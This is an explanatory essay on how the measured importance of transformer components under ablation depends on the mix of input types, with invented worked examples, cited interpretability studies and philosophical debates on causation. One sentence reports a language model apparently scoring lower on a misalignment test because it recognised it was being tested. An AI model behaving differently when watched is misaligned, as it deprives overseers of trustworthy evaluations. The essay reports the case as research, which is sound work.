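# How the measured influence of a neural network component depends on the input distribution

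## Background: ablation effects and their average over inputs

Ablation is a way to measure what a part of a neural network contributes to its output. A researcher disables the part, runs the network again on the same data and records how much the output changes. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, use ablation to rank the parts of a model by importance and to test explanations of particular behaviours. Engineers use it to decide which parts they can remove to make a model smaller. Both usually report the average change over a dataset. When a part matters more for some kinds of input than for others, that average depends on how much of each kind the dataset contains, so a different dataset can change the average's size or sign, or the part's rank among other parts.

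### Components and how to disable them

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can disable separately. Most ablation research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, a small network of thousands of neurons that processes each token on its own. Some models have several alternative MLP blocks per layer, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

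Ablating a component means overwriting its output with an uninformative value, leaving the rest of the network alone, and letting the change propagate through the later layers. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) make "uninformative" precise by requiring the replacement to be statistically independent of the current input. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input, drawn at random, and researchers usually average the resulting effects over many draws.

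To remove a single attention head's contribution, its output has to be zeroed before the layer mixes it with the outputs of the other heads. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 heads, each attention layer puts the outputs of its twelve heads side by side and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Zeroing a head-sized slice after that multiplication removes an arbitrary blend of all twelve. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and compared it with the correct version. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

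### The effect on a single input

The per-input effect, written d(x), is the change in a chosen output metric on one input x when the researcher ablates the component. With the loss as the metric (for a language model, typically minus the log-probability of the correct next token), it is

d(x) = loss of the ablated network on x − loss of the intact network on x.

d(x) measures how much worse the network does on input x without the component, so a negative value means that the network does better without it.

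In causal inference terms, d(x) is a total effect, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect*, because it includes everything that later layers do in response to the ablation. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of a 7-billion-parameter language model, changes in later layers compensated for about 70% of the lost signal. A small d(x) therefore shows that the network can manage without the component on that input, but not that the component was doing nothing.

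Outside neural networks, the effect of an intervention on an individual usually cannot be measured. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook on epidemiological methods, use the example of a heart transplant. A patient either gets a new heart or does not, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient. Researchers have to compare different patients, and if surgeons tend to operate on the sicker ones, the comparison mixes the effect of the operation with the effect of being sicker. This problem is called confounding, and much of the book is about how to remove it.

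A researcher can run a neural network twice on the same input, once with a component intact and once without it, and observe both outcomes with nothing else changed. McGrath and colleagues call this situation "almost the opposite" of most real-world causal analysis, because the researcher knows the full causal model, including every parameter, and can intervene on it at will.

One difficulty that applies to both patients and networks is that an average effect depends on the population. Hernán and Robins write that defining an individual effect requires an outcome, two actions to compare and an individual, while defining an average effect requires a well-defined population in place of the individual. In their invented example of a family of twenty Greek gods, ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without it, so the average effect is zero. But six of the ten women would die with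 the transplant and four without it, while four of the ten men would die with it and six without it. The average effect is therefore zero only in a population that is half female, and in a population with more women than men the transplant does harm on average.

### The average as a weighted sum

The same arithmetic governs ablation. Suppose that a researcher divides inputs into types, such as languages, domains or prompt templates, so that every input belongs to exactly one. The type effect d_g is the mean of d(x) over the inputs of type g. If type g makes up a share p_g of a distribution of inputs, the aggregate influence of the component over that distribution is

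I(p) = Σ_g p_g d_g.

This decomposition is an identity, so it holds however the network works. It depends on taking a difference on each input and then averaging, and scores that are ratios may not decompose this way.

An invented example with three attention heads shows how much a head's average ablation effect can depend on the share of each input type. The two types are repeated text (passages in which an earlier string of words recurs) and ordinary prose. Effects are measured as increases in loss. The ablation method is the same throughout, so each head has a fixed effect on each type.

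| Head | Effect on repeated text | Effect on ordinary prose | Average with 5% repeated text | Average with 50% repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.195 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.405 | 0.45 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 | −0.20 |

On a dataset with 5% repeated text, head B looks about twice as important as head A. On a dataset with 50%, head A looks more than twice as important as head B. The two averages are equal when 0.1 + 1.9p = 0.4 + 0.1p, where p is the share of repeated text, which gives p = 1/6. Head C helps on prose and does harm on repeated text. Its average effect is 0.2 − 0.8p, which changes sign at p = 25%. A researcher using a dataset with that share of repeated text would measure an average of zero and conclude that head C does nothing.

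An interaction is a difference in type effects between input types. The difference is 1.9 for head A, 0.1 for head B and −0.8 for head C. Epidemiologists call this effect modification, and Hernán and Robins reserve "interaction" for the joint effect of two treatments. Without an interaction, every type effect equals the same number d, and I(p) does not depend on the shares p_g. Since the shares sum to one, I(p) = d Σ_g p_g = d.

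A change of rank or sign requires an interaction, but an interaction does not always produce one. Head A can have the larger average effect on one mixture and head B on another only if each has the larger effect on at least one input type, because a head that leads on every type leads on every mixture. A head's average effect can change sign only if its effects on different input types have different signs. Heads A and B will appear useful on any dataset.

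Real heads can be as uneven as head A. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied a head in the language model Pythia-1.4B that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "14" into "15". They ran the model on 128 random 512-token passages from its training data and found where the head's direct contribution to the output lowered the loss. Such successions accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction. Much of the rest came from acronyms, copying earlier words, and cases where the right answer was some later member of a sequence. This head would presumably have a higher average effect on a corpus of legal texts with numbered clauses than on a corpus of dialogue.

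Not every head with a large effect on one task has an interaction of this kind. Huang picked the five heads of GPT-2 small with the largest effects on a copying task, where the model sees four words and then the first three again. On fresh examples of the task, ablating one of the five lowered log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. On simple addition, the average drop was only 0.139 nats smaller. About 8% of randomly drawn sets of five heads showed a gap at least that large. In a rerun with 500 examples, the gap shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets had a gap at least that large. The proportion of copying to arithmetic in a dataset may therefore hardly change the average effect of ablating these five heads.

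In Huang's experiment, all 144 heads ranked in nearly the same order on both halves of the copying data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. This is evidence that the ranking isn't due to sampling noise. But both halves came from the same generator of four-word lists, so their agreement doesn't show whether the ranking would be similar on other text.

### How far the average can move

For two mixtures p and q of the same types, subtracting one weighted sum from the other gives

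I(q) − I(p) = Σ_g (q_g − p_g) d_g.

When the share of repeated text rises from 5% to 50%, the share of the other type falls by the same amount, so each head's average changes by 0.45 times its interaction. The change is 0.855 for head A, 0.045 for head B and −0.36 for head C. Head B's average is nearly the same on both datasets because ablating it has nearly the same effect on both types of text.

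There is also a simple upper limit. Both sets of shares sum to one, so whatever share some types gain, other types lose. The total amount that changes hands is the total variation distance between the mixtures, TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_g |q_g − p_g|. The average rises most if all of that share leaves the type with the smallest effect and goes to the type with the largest, and it falls most if the share goes the opposite way. Hence

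|I(q) − I(p)| ≤ TV(p, q) × (largest d_g − smallest d_g).

The change equals the bound when there are two types, but it can be smaller when there are more. For example, if ordinary prose is split into news and fiction, head A has an effect of 0.1 on each, and 30 points of share move from news to fiction, the bound allows a change of 0.3 × 1.9 = 0.57, but the average stays the same. A researcher who knows the new shares exactly doesn't need the bound and can recompute the average from the type effects, which is called standardization. The bound is useful when the researcher knows only roughly how far apart the two mixtures are. If nothing is known about the new mixture, the distance can be as large as one, and the average can fall anywhere between the smallest and the largest type effect.

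All of this assumes that the type effects themselves stay put when the mixture changes. Under some common methods of ablation they do not.

### The two roles of a dataset

Mean and resample ablation use data in two ways. Inputs from the reference distribution supply the replacement values, and researchers measure the effect on inputs from the source distribution and average it over them. Papers often use one dataset for both. Gould and colleagues took the mean output of the attention head they studied over the same batch of text on which they then measured its importance, and Li and Janson's definitions use a single distribution D in both roles. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads that appear when developers train a model to reason, writes the reference distribution separately, which makes it easier to see that the two can differ.

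We write the effect on one input x as d(x; R), where R is the reference distribution. If someone measures a component on two datasets and recomputes the mean for each, the weights on the inputs change, but so does every d(x; R), because the replacement value is different. The weighted-sum identity accounts only for the change in weights.

Suppose a component writes a single number, 1 on repeated text and 0 on prose, and the loss rises by 2.0 for each unit by which ablation displaces that number. If 5% of the reference distribution is repeated text, the mean is 0.05, so mean ablation raises the loss by 1.9 on repeated text and 0.1 on prose. The average increase over the same distribution is 0.19. If the share of repeated text rises to 20% and the replacement stays at 0.05, the average becomes 0.46. If the researcher recomputes the mean, the replacement becomes 0.20, the increases become 1.6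 on repeated text and 0.4 on prose, and their average becomes 0.64. Of the total rise from 0.19 to 0.64, 0.27 comes from the new mix of inputs and 0.18 from the new replacement value. If the mean is instead taken over a balanced dataset, ablation raises the loss by 1.0 on both types, so the effect no longer depends on the type of text, even though the network and the inputs of each type are unchanged.

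Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe the same dependence in language models that judge statements true or false. They place every replacement value for a neuron on a scale where +1 is the neuron's natural value for the statement, −1 is its value for a matching statement of the opposite class, and 0 is halfway between. If each class has one typical value, their definition implies that mean ablation sets the neuron to 2q − 1 on this scale, where q is the share of the statement's own class in the reference distribution. A balanced reference distribution therefore sets the neuron to 0. If 90% of the reference statements are true, mean ablation sets the neuron to 0.8 for a true statement, which barely changes it, and to −0.8 for a false one, which is close to the value it would have for the matching true statement.

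The measured effect of an ablation depends heavily on the replacement value. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For each component, they searched for the constant replacement that raises the loss least. For the median component, this increase was 33.0% of the increase under mean ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. They conclude that the damage measured by the older methods comes mostly from inserting a misleading value, which they call spoofing, and comparatively little from losing information. Neither mean nor zero ablation is always less damaging than the other. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero ablation significantly less damaging than mean ablation.

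Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example of each role, both using sentences that contain two names. They scored how well a circuit, a small set of components said to carry out the task, reproduces the model's behaviour when all other components are mean-ablated. The score rose steadily as they computed the mean over more prompts. The score also differed between input types, and was higher when the names came in one order than in the other.

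The remedy is to compute the replacement values once, from a single reference distribution, and keep them fixed while the source distribution varies. Zero ablation always uses the same value, though the later layers may never have received that value in training. Li and Janson choose their best constant to suit D, so it must also be kept fixed for comparisons between mixtures to be meaningful.

The choice of which reference distribution to hold fixed also affects what the ablation removes. Miller and colleagues point out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference distribution and preserve whatever is constant in it. *Thinking Sparks!* recommends a reference that matches the test prompts in template and token position, which makes sense when all the prompts share one template. With several input types, following this advice would mean using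 a separate reference for each. The average effect would still equal the weighted sum of the type effects, since each type effect would stay fixed as the shares changed. But a difference between two type effects would then reflect a difference in the intervention as well as in the input, a problem that Hernán and Robins describe in medicine as different versions of a treatment. The component that writes 1 on repeated text and 0 on prose would have no effect in either type, because its output never varies within a type.

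## Choosing the input distribution the claim is about

Head A has a larger average effect than head B only when repeated text makes up more than a sixth of the inputs. The claim "Head A matters more than head B" is therefore true or false only once someone specifies which inputs it is about. The target distribution is the one the researcher wants the claim to cover. It often differs from the source distribution, on which the researcher measured the effects. The right target depends on what the researcher wants to know, so no measurement can determine it.

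### Candidates and the questions they answer

The table applies five common choices of input distribution to the three invented heads, assuming that repeated text makes up 30% of a coding assistant's traffic, 5% of a pretraining corpus, and all of a task template.

| Target | Question | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment traffic (30%) | What would removing the head cost in use? | 0.67 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
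| Pretraining text (5%) | How much does the head contribute to the training objective? | 0.195 | 0.405 | 0.16 |
| Task template (100%) | How much does the model rely on the head for this behaviour? | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Equal weight per type (50%) | How much does the head matter if all types count the same? | 1.05 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Worst type | How much damage could removal do to any one type? | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

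Deployment traffic, the inputs that users send, suits an engineer who is deciding which components to remove, because the average over it measures how much each removal will hurt the model's performance in use. But traffic is often private, and it changes as people find new uses for a model. The engineer also has to choose whether to average over requests or tokens. If repeated text makes up 5% of requests, but those requests are long and contain 30% of the tokens, head B has the larger average effect per request but head A has the larger one per token.

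Developers first train a language model on pretraining text, a large general corpus. Gould, Ong and colleagues measured their successor head on this kind of text. Averaging a head's influence over this text is a natural way to study why training produced the head, because training lowered the loss on that text. The average is a worse guide to the head's influence in a chat assistant, because users may send little that resembles the corpus and developers have usually trained the assistant further on other data.

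A task template is a fixed sentence pattern with slots for names, numbers or other items. Researchers use it to study how a model carries out one behaviour because it holds nearly everything else constant. The gap between heads A and B is wider on the template than on any mixture. But the result applies only to that behaviour, and perhaps only to that wording. Some researchers narrow the target further by looking for one circuit per mechanism instead of one per task.

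Equal weighting is appropriate when a rare type should count as much as a common one, for example in a claim that a head serves every language a model supports. Its weakness is that the result depends on how the researcher divides the inputs, even if the network and the text stay the same. If someone splits ordinary prose into five types, and each head behaves the same way on all five, the weight of repeated text falls from a half to a sixth and heads A and B tie at 0.417. With six types of prose, head B ranks higher.

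A head's worst input type is the one on which removing the head does the most damage. No mixture of the types can produce a larger average effect, so the engineer doesn't need to know each type's share of the inputs. But ranking heads by their worst type compares them on different inputs, since the worst type is repeated text for head A and ordinary prose for head C. The largest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too large. If the claim is that a head is useful everywhere, the relevant number is its smallest effect on any type, which is 0.1 for head A, 0.4 for head B and −0.6 for head C. Head B ranks first by this measure.

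### The distribution as a parameter

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, wrote the choice of inputs into the definition of influence. They split a network into a lower part h, which turns an input x into a vector z of neuron activations, and an upper part g, which turns z into the output. The influence of neuron j is then

χ_j(f, P) = ∫ (∂g/∂z_j at h(x)) P(x) dx,

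where f is the whole network's output and P is what they call the distribution of interest. The derivative measures how fast the output responds to a small change in the neuron, so this is a measure of sensitivity and not of what ablation would do. The averaging is the same. If P puts all its weight on one image, the result concerns a single classification. If P covers the images of cats, it concerns how the network handles cats, and if P covers the whole dataset, it picks out neurons with a general influence. The output f is a separate choice, which they call the quantity of interest. It might be the score for "cat", or that score minus the score for "dog".

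The formula follows from axioms. One of them, distribution linearity, requires the influence over a mixture to equal the weighted sum of the influences over its parts. For a finite number of input types, this is the identity underlying I(p). Another axiom requires influence to depend only on the model's behaviour at inputs that P can produce, because its behaviour elsewhere is unpredictable. Average ablation effects obey the first axiom but can violate the spirit of the second, since a replacement value such as zero may be one the neuron never takes on inputs from P.

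Leino and colleagues ranked the 4,096 neurons in one layer of VGG16, an image classifier, by their influence, measured over the images of a single class. They kept fewer than a quarter of the neurons and set the rest to zero. Compared with the full network, the reduced network's recognition rate rose from 14% to 71% for chainsaws and from 65% to 95% for pelicans, with no false alarms in either case. They had tuned the number of neurons for each class to get the best recognition rate. When they ranked neurons by average activation instead, the best rate for chainsaws was 21%. The experiment shows that influence is a better guide than activation to which neurons to keep, but not how much the choice of input distribution P contributed, because they did not try a ranking over all images.

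They also compared ranking the neurons separately for each image with using one average ranking for the whole class, and the results were nearly the same. For pixels, the individual and average rankings differed much more. A class average was therefore a reasonable summary of what the neurons did on individual images in that class, but a poor summary for pixels.

### How far published claims reach

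Authors seldom have to state the input distribution P, and their wording can suggest more than they measured. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) scored 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers on a three-step scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first step is association, such as finding that a head is active when a behaviour occurs. The second is intervention, which includes ablation. The third is what would have happened in a particular case, and they also put claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique at this step. They scored each claim once for its method and once for its wording, and counted "encodes" and "the circuit" as third-step language. A claim had a gap if its wording ranked above its method.

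The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the first round of scoring under human oversight. It found a gap in 53.5% of the 185 claims with valid scores, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The average rate was highest for papers on circuit discovery, at 64%. The overall figure fell to 47.0% when the researchers excluded gaps that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb.

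Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then scored all the claims again from the same instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the methods but 0.56 for the wording, below the 0.6 threshold they had set in advance. Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9% of claims this time. Agreement on the annotators' confidence was close to chance, at 0.11. Opus 4.5 had been less confident about claims with larger gaps in the first round, but given this low agreement, that pattern may be specific to one model rather than a sign that those claims are harder to judge.

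"About half" is therefore a rough estimate, and it concerns how claims are worded. The annotators scored "may encode" the same as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. The scale also fits ablation imperfectly. Running a network on one input with and without a head shows what happens in that case, which is arguably third-step evidence for that input.

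A claim can also be too broad even when it is on the same step as its evidence, and this problem matters more for averages. "Ablating head C raises the loss" is a second-step claim, and an ablation on ordinary prose is second-step evidence, so there would be no gap, but the claim would still be false for repeated text. Joshi and colleagues name generalising from a single distribution as a common problem. Their gap score doesn't capture it, but their checklist for authors has an entry for what a result applies to. Their example limits a finding to English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small.

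Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want journals and conferences to ask authors to state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a causal claim to follow from the data. Economists routinely state theirs. Authors would say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list their assumptions by number, give reasons for believing each one, and provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

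To show the need, they looked for sections on identification assumptions in ten papers they had picked to cover the main methods, and found none. Two coders also found none in a set of 30 papers, but this adds little because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which would rarely reveal whether the main text had such a section.

Lin and Liu reply to three objections. They would exempt authors who avoid causal language, in response to the view that interpretability is engineering and not causal science. They prescribe no particular framework, in response to the worry that formal disclosure is premature. They concede that the sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to look for substance.

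They ask authors who use activation patching, a family of methods that includes resample ablation, to disclose three assumptions: that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel ones, and that the metric captures the behaviour. None concerns the mix of inputs, so an author could address all three and still report an average for head C without saying how much of the data was repeated text. It would be more useful to say that ablating head C raises the loss by 0.16 on average over a corpus with 5% repeated text, but lowers it if that share exceeds 25%.

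In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend studying such variation by testing an explanation under changed conditions and revising its level of description if necessary. Sometimes the components change while the algorithm they carry out stays much the same, so only the claim about the algorithm generalises.

### Whether success on a proxy task is enough

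A pragmatist may doubt that any of this is necessary if a method works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described its move away from reverse-engineering networks. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, chosen because success on them should bring the real goal closer. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, cites a case in which the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored a suspicious 0% for misalignment on a test, then 8% after researchers subtracted an internal direction associated with awareness of being tested. The result was useful without a full account of how the model works.

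Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside the proxy's distribution. They point to classifiers that were built on a model's internal features and failed when the inputs changed. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* makes the related criticism that the pragmatic approach doesn't explain how a researcher would notice when a proxy had stopped tracking the goal.

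For head C, whether removal appears to help depends on the choice of proxy. Removing the head lowers the loss by 0.6 on a proxy task made of repeated text, but raises it by 0.16 in a product with 5% repeated text. If the proxy is instead a random sample of the product's own traffic, an engineer gets the right answer without dividing the inputs into types or knowing what the head does. The pragmatic view is sound in that case, at least until the traffic changes. Formal transport criteria address whether an effect carries over to different inputs.

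### Whether a mixed average is a causal fact

Philosophers had a similar argument decades earlier about causes such as smoking. In *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, Cartwright (1979) proposed that C causes E if and only if C makes E more probable in every situation where all the other causes of E are held fixed. Her main reason was confounding, which can hide the harm smoking does to the heart if smokers exercise more than other people. Ablation avoids this problem because the ablated and intact runs use the same inputs.

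Interaction is harder to avoid. Cartwright gives the example of an acid and an alkali, two poisons that may each kill alone but may have no effect together. She counts three causal truths, one for each poison alone and one for the combination. By the same method, there are two truths about head C, that it lowers the loss on ordinary prose and that it raises the loss on repeated text. There is no further law that head C lowers the loss. Cartwright wanted causal laws to be independent of anyone's interests, and the separate effects on each type of text meet that standard better than an average whose weights a researcher has to choose.

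Contextual unanimity is the requirement that a cause act in the same direction in every background context. Ellery Eells defended it but made causal claims relative to a population. Christopher Hitchcock explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* (2010) that, for Eells, a factor is a mixed cause in the population as a whole if it raises the probability of an effect in some contexts and lowers it in others. The same factor can still be a positive cause in one subpopulation and a negative cause in another. Head C is a mixed cause on any dataset that contains both types of text, whether repeated text makes up 1% of it or 99%.

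John Dupré had objected in 1984 that this standard is too strict. Suppose that a rare gene makes smoking protect its carriers against lung cancer. Unanimity would then make it false that smoking causes lung cancer, although few people would give up the claim on learning of the gene. Dupré proposed to count C as a cause of E if it raises the probability of E in a fair sample, one that represents the mix of relevant factors in the population:

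Σ_B P(E | C, B) P(B) > Σ_B P(E | not C, B) P(B),

where B ranges over the background contexts. Subtracting the right side from the left gives a weighted average of the differences within each context, which has the same form as I(p). Eells himself used this quantity as a measure of "average degree of causal significance", but he did not think that it settled whether something was a cause.

Eells answered with a hypothetical case much like head C, in which smoking prevents heart attacks in people who exercise and causes them in people who don't. On Dupré's account, whether smoking causes heart attacks depends on how many people exercise. Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, accepted this conclusion and saw nothing odd in it. He argued that smoking might have protected everyone's heart if our biochemistry were different, and he saw no reason why its effect shouldn't also depend on people's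 habits. For him, an opposite effect in a subpopulation adds to the claim about the whole population and doesn't refute it. On this view, it is a causal fact that head C lowers the loss on a corpus with 5% repeated text, and also a causal fact that it raises the loss on a corpus with 50%.

Several of Dupré's objections to unanimity apply to ablation. He found it arbitrary that unanimity lets an effect vary in strength by any amount but not change direction. Head A passes the test although its effect is twenty times as large on repeated text as on prose, while head C fails although its interaction is less than half as large as head A's. Unanimity is also fragile, since a single strange prompt on which head B does harm would make it false that head B is useful. It is also hard to check, because n yes-or-no factors produce 2ⁿ contexts. With 31 factors there would be over two billion, which Dupré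 compared with the size of the human population. Unlike researchers who study people, those who study models can write prompts for contexts that a dataset lacks, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

Averaging can hide a head's effects. At 25% repeated text, head C's average effect is zero, so Dupré's criterion doesn't distinguish it from a head that has no effect on any input. Eells's term "mixed" distinguishes the two.

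Hitchcock concludes that the dispute is about how to use the word "cause", since the two sides agree about which factors are causally relevant. This seems right for head C. Both sides could accept that its effect is 0.2 on prose and −0.6 on repeated text, but they would disagree about whether "head C lowers the loss" is true of a corpus with 5% repeated text. Readers can't tell which usage an author has in mind, so the claim needs to be accompanied by the effect on each type of text and each type's share of the corpus.

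### Lewontin's argument against variance as a guide to causes

The geneticist Richard Lewontin criticized statistics of this kind more broadly in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). Analysis of variance divides the variation of a trait in a population into parts due to genes, to environment and to their interaction. Some psychologists had used the genetic share of variation in IQ to argue that better schooling would do little. Lewontin replied that even if genes accounted for all the variation in a trait today, a simple change of environment could still alter the trait completely.

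He called analysis of variance a local analysis, because its results depend on which genotypes and environments happen to be common. He thought geneticists should instead study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. In one of his examples, two genotypes both grow larger as the temperature rises, but their curves cross, and neither has the advantage across the whole range of temperatures. If most of the population lives in the cold, however, one genotype looks consistently better and an analysis of variance finds hardly any interaction. Researchers who then assume that interactions are negligible are relying on the narrow range of conditions they sampled. The mix of environments stops mattering only when the curves are parallel.

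For an attention head, the corresponding table lists the loss on each type of text with the head and without it. For head C, the intact network does better on prose and the ablated one does better on repeated text. If ablation has the same effect on every input within a type, the variance of head C's effect across a corpus is p(1 − p) × 0.8², where p is the share of repeated text. With 1% repeated text, the variance is about 0.006 and the head lowers the loss by 0.19 on average. With 50%, the variance is 0.16, about 25 times as large, and the head raises the loss on average.

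Both averages are still correct under Lewontin's argument. Each comes from an intervention and predicts what removing the head would do to a model that runs on that corpus. Lewontin allowed that analysis of variance is legitimate for some purposes, such as predicting how fast selection will change a particular population. He objected to treating a local figure as a description of how the parts work in general. The norm of reaction for a complex human trait is impossible to measure, he noted, because nobody can test the same genotype in a variety of environments, but a researcher can run the same network on any text. For head C the effects to report are 0.2 and −0.6, and with the replacement value fixed, neither depends on how common each type is.

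## Dividing inputs into types and testing whether the effect differs between them

The invented heads had known type effects, but a researcher studying a real network has to choose the types, estimate the effect on each from a limited sample, and test whether the estimates differ by more than chance would produce.

### Types from known labels

It is easiest to start by dividing inputs according to labels that come with the data, such as language, domain or prompt template. These labels exist before anyone runs an ablation, they apply to new inputs, and a researcher can count how common each one is in a target distribution.

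Difficulty is a less straightforward label if it is defined by the intact network's loss, because that loss is also part of the effect d(x), the ablated loss minus the intact loss. A loss near zero can hardly fall further, so ablation will tend to raise the loss on easy inputs whatever the component does. Rating difficulty with a different model weakens this link between the label and the effect.

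The labels that matter vary between models, so they are hard to predict. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied two-name sentences like those that Li and Janson used, which the model should complete with the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 small processed these sentences differently depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the wording mattered more than the order of the names.

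### Types from clustering

Franco and colleagues found these groups by clustering, which needs no labels. They wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of two name orders and 15 wordings, and kept the ones the model completed correctly. For each prompt, they traced a circuit backwards from the output, looking for the signals from earlier components that made each attention head attend where it did. Tracing requires a single run of the network and no ablation.

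They then turned each circuit into a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for every signal that appeared in any circuit. A signal here is a connection between two components together with the vector-space direction that carries the information. GPT-2 small has 658,944 possible signals, and the average circuit used about 224 of them.

The distance between two circuits was the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of their combined signals that they share. If one circuit has signals a, b, c and d and another has b, c, d and e, they share three out of five and the distance is 0.4. The clustering starts with each prompt in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. This produces a tree, and cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the prompt families. To summarize a family, Franco and colleagues picked the circuit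 with the smallest average distance to the others in it.

The tree for GPT-2 small split into two families, one for each name order. The tree for Pythia-160M had more families, which were smaller and followed the prompts' wording, and the tree for Gemma-2 2B did not split cleanly by either name order or wording. In the multilingual model mGPT, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by name order and then by language.

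The difference between the families is real but small. In GPT-2 small, the average distance between two circuits with the same name order was 96% to 98% of the average over all pairs. Each order supplied about half of the circuits, so those with different orders were on average only about 6% further apart than those with the same order. Most of the variation was between prompts in the same family.

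Circuits can also differ between input types without an interaction in the sense used here. One attention head that copies the correct name to the output appeared in the representative circuits of both GPT-2 families but received different signals in each. For one name order, the signals marked the correct name as the second item in a pair, and for the other they were more general cues about sentence structure. Ablating this head could still do the same damage in both families. To group inputs by ablation effects instead, a researcher can list each input's d(x) for every head and cluster the lists, as some circuit discovery methods do with approximate scores.

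### Estimating the type effects and testing whether they are equal

Suppose a researcher ablates heads A and C on 50 passages of repeated text and 50 of ordinary prose, and the sample means equal the true type effects. The standard error of a type effect is s_g = σ_g / √n_g, where σ_g is the standard deviation of d(x) within the type and n_g is the number of passages. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean.

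| Head | Type of text | Mean effect | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repeated | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 1.58 to 2.42 |
| A | Prose | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.07 | −0.04 to 0.24 |
| C | Repeated | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.17 | −0.93 to −0.27 |
| C | Prose | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.14 | −0.08 to 0.48 |

The passage is the unit of sampling. Tokens in the same passage tend to have related effects, so counting each token as a separate observation would make the intervals too narrow.

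The standard test of equal type effects, which Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, describe for clinical trials, uses the statistic

T = Σ_g (d_g − d̄)² / s_g²,

where d̄ is the mean of the type effects with weights 1/s_g². If all G types have the same true effect, T follows a chi-squared distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The weights in d̄ reflect how precise each estimate is and have nothing to do with how common the types are, so d̄ is not an aggregate influence that anyone should report.

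With two types, T is the squared difference divided by the sum of the squared standard errors. For head A, T is 1.9² / 0.05 = 72, and for head C it is 0.8² / 0.0488 = 13.1. Both exceed 3.84, the 5% threshold for one degree of freedom. The p-value for head C is about 0.0003.

An effect can be present on two types of input but significant on only one when each type is tested separately. Head A's effect is significant on repeated text but not on prose, where its true effect is 0.1 and 50 passages are too few to detect it. It would be a mistake to conclude from these tests that the head has an effect only on repeated text. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* reports that this mistake is common in medicine and recommends testing the interaction directly.

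No test can establish that an effect is present in one group and exactly zero in another, because data can never rule out a very small effect. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) proposes testing instead whether one effect is more than κ times as large as the other, for a chosen number κ. Head A's data, from 50 passages of each type, support any κ up to about nine, so they can support the claim that its effect is at least nine times as large on repeated text, but not that the effect occurs only there.

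### Variation between types and within them

A significant T shows that the type effects differ, but not how much of the variation in d(x) the types account for. The variance of d(x) over a mixture splits exactly into two parts:

Var[d(x)] = Σ_g p_g (d_g − I(p))² + Σ_g p_g σ_g².

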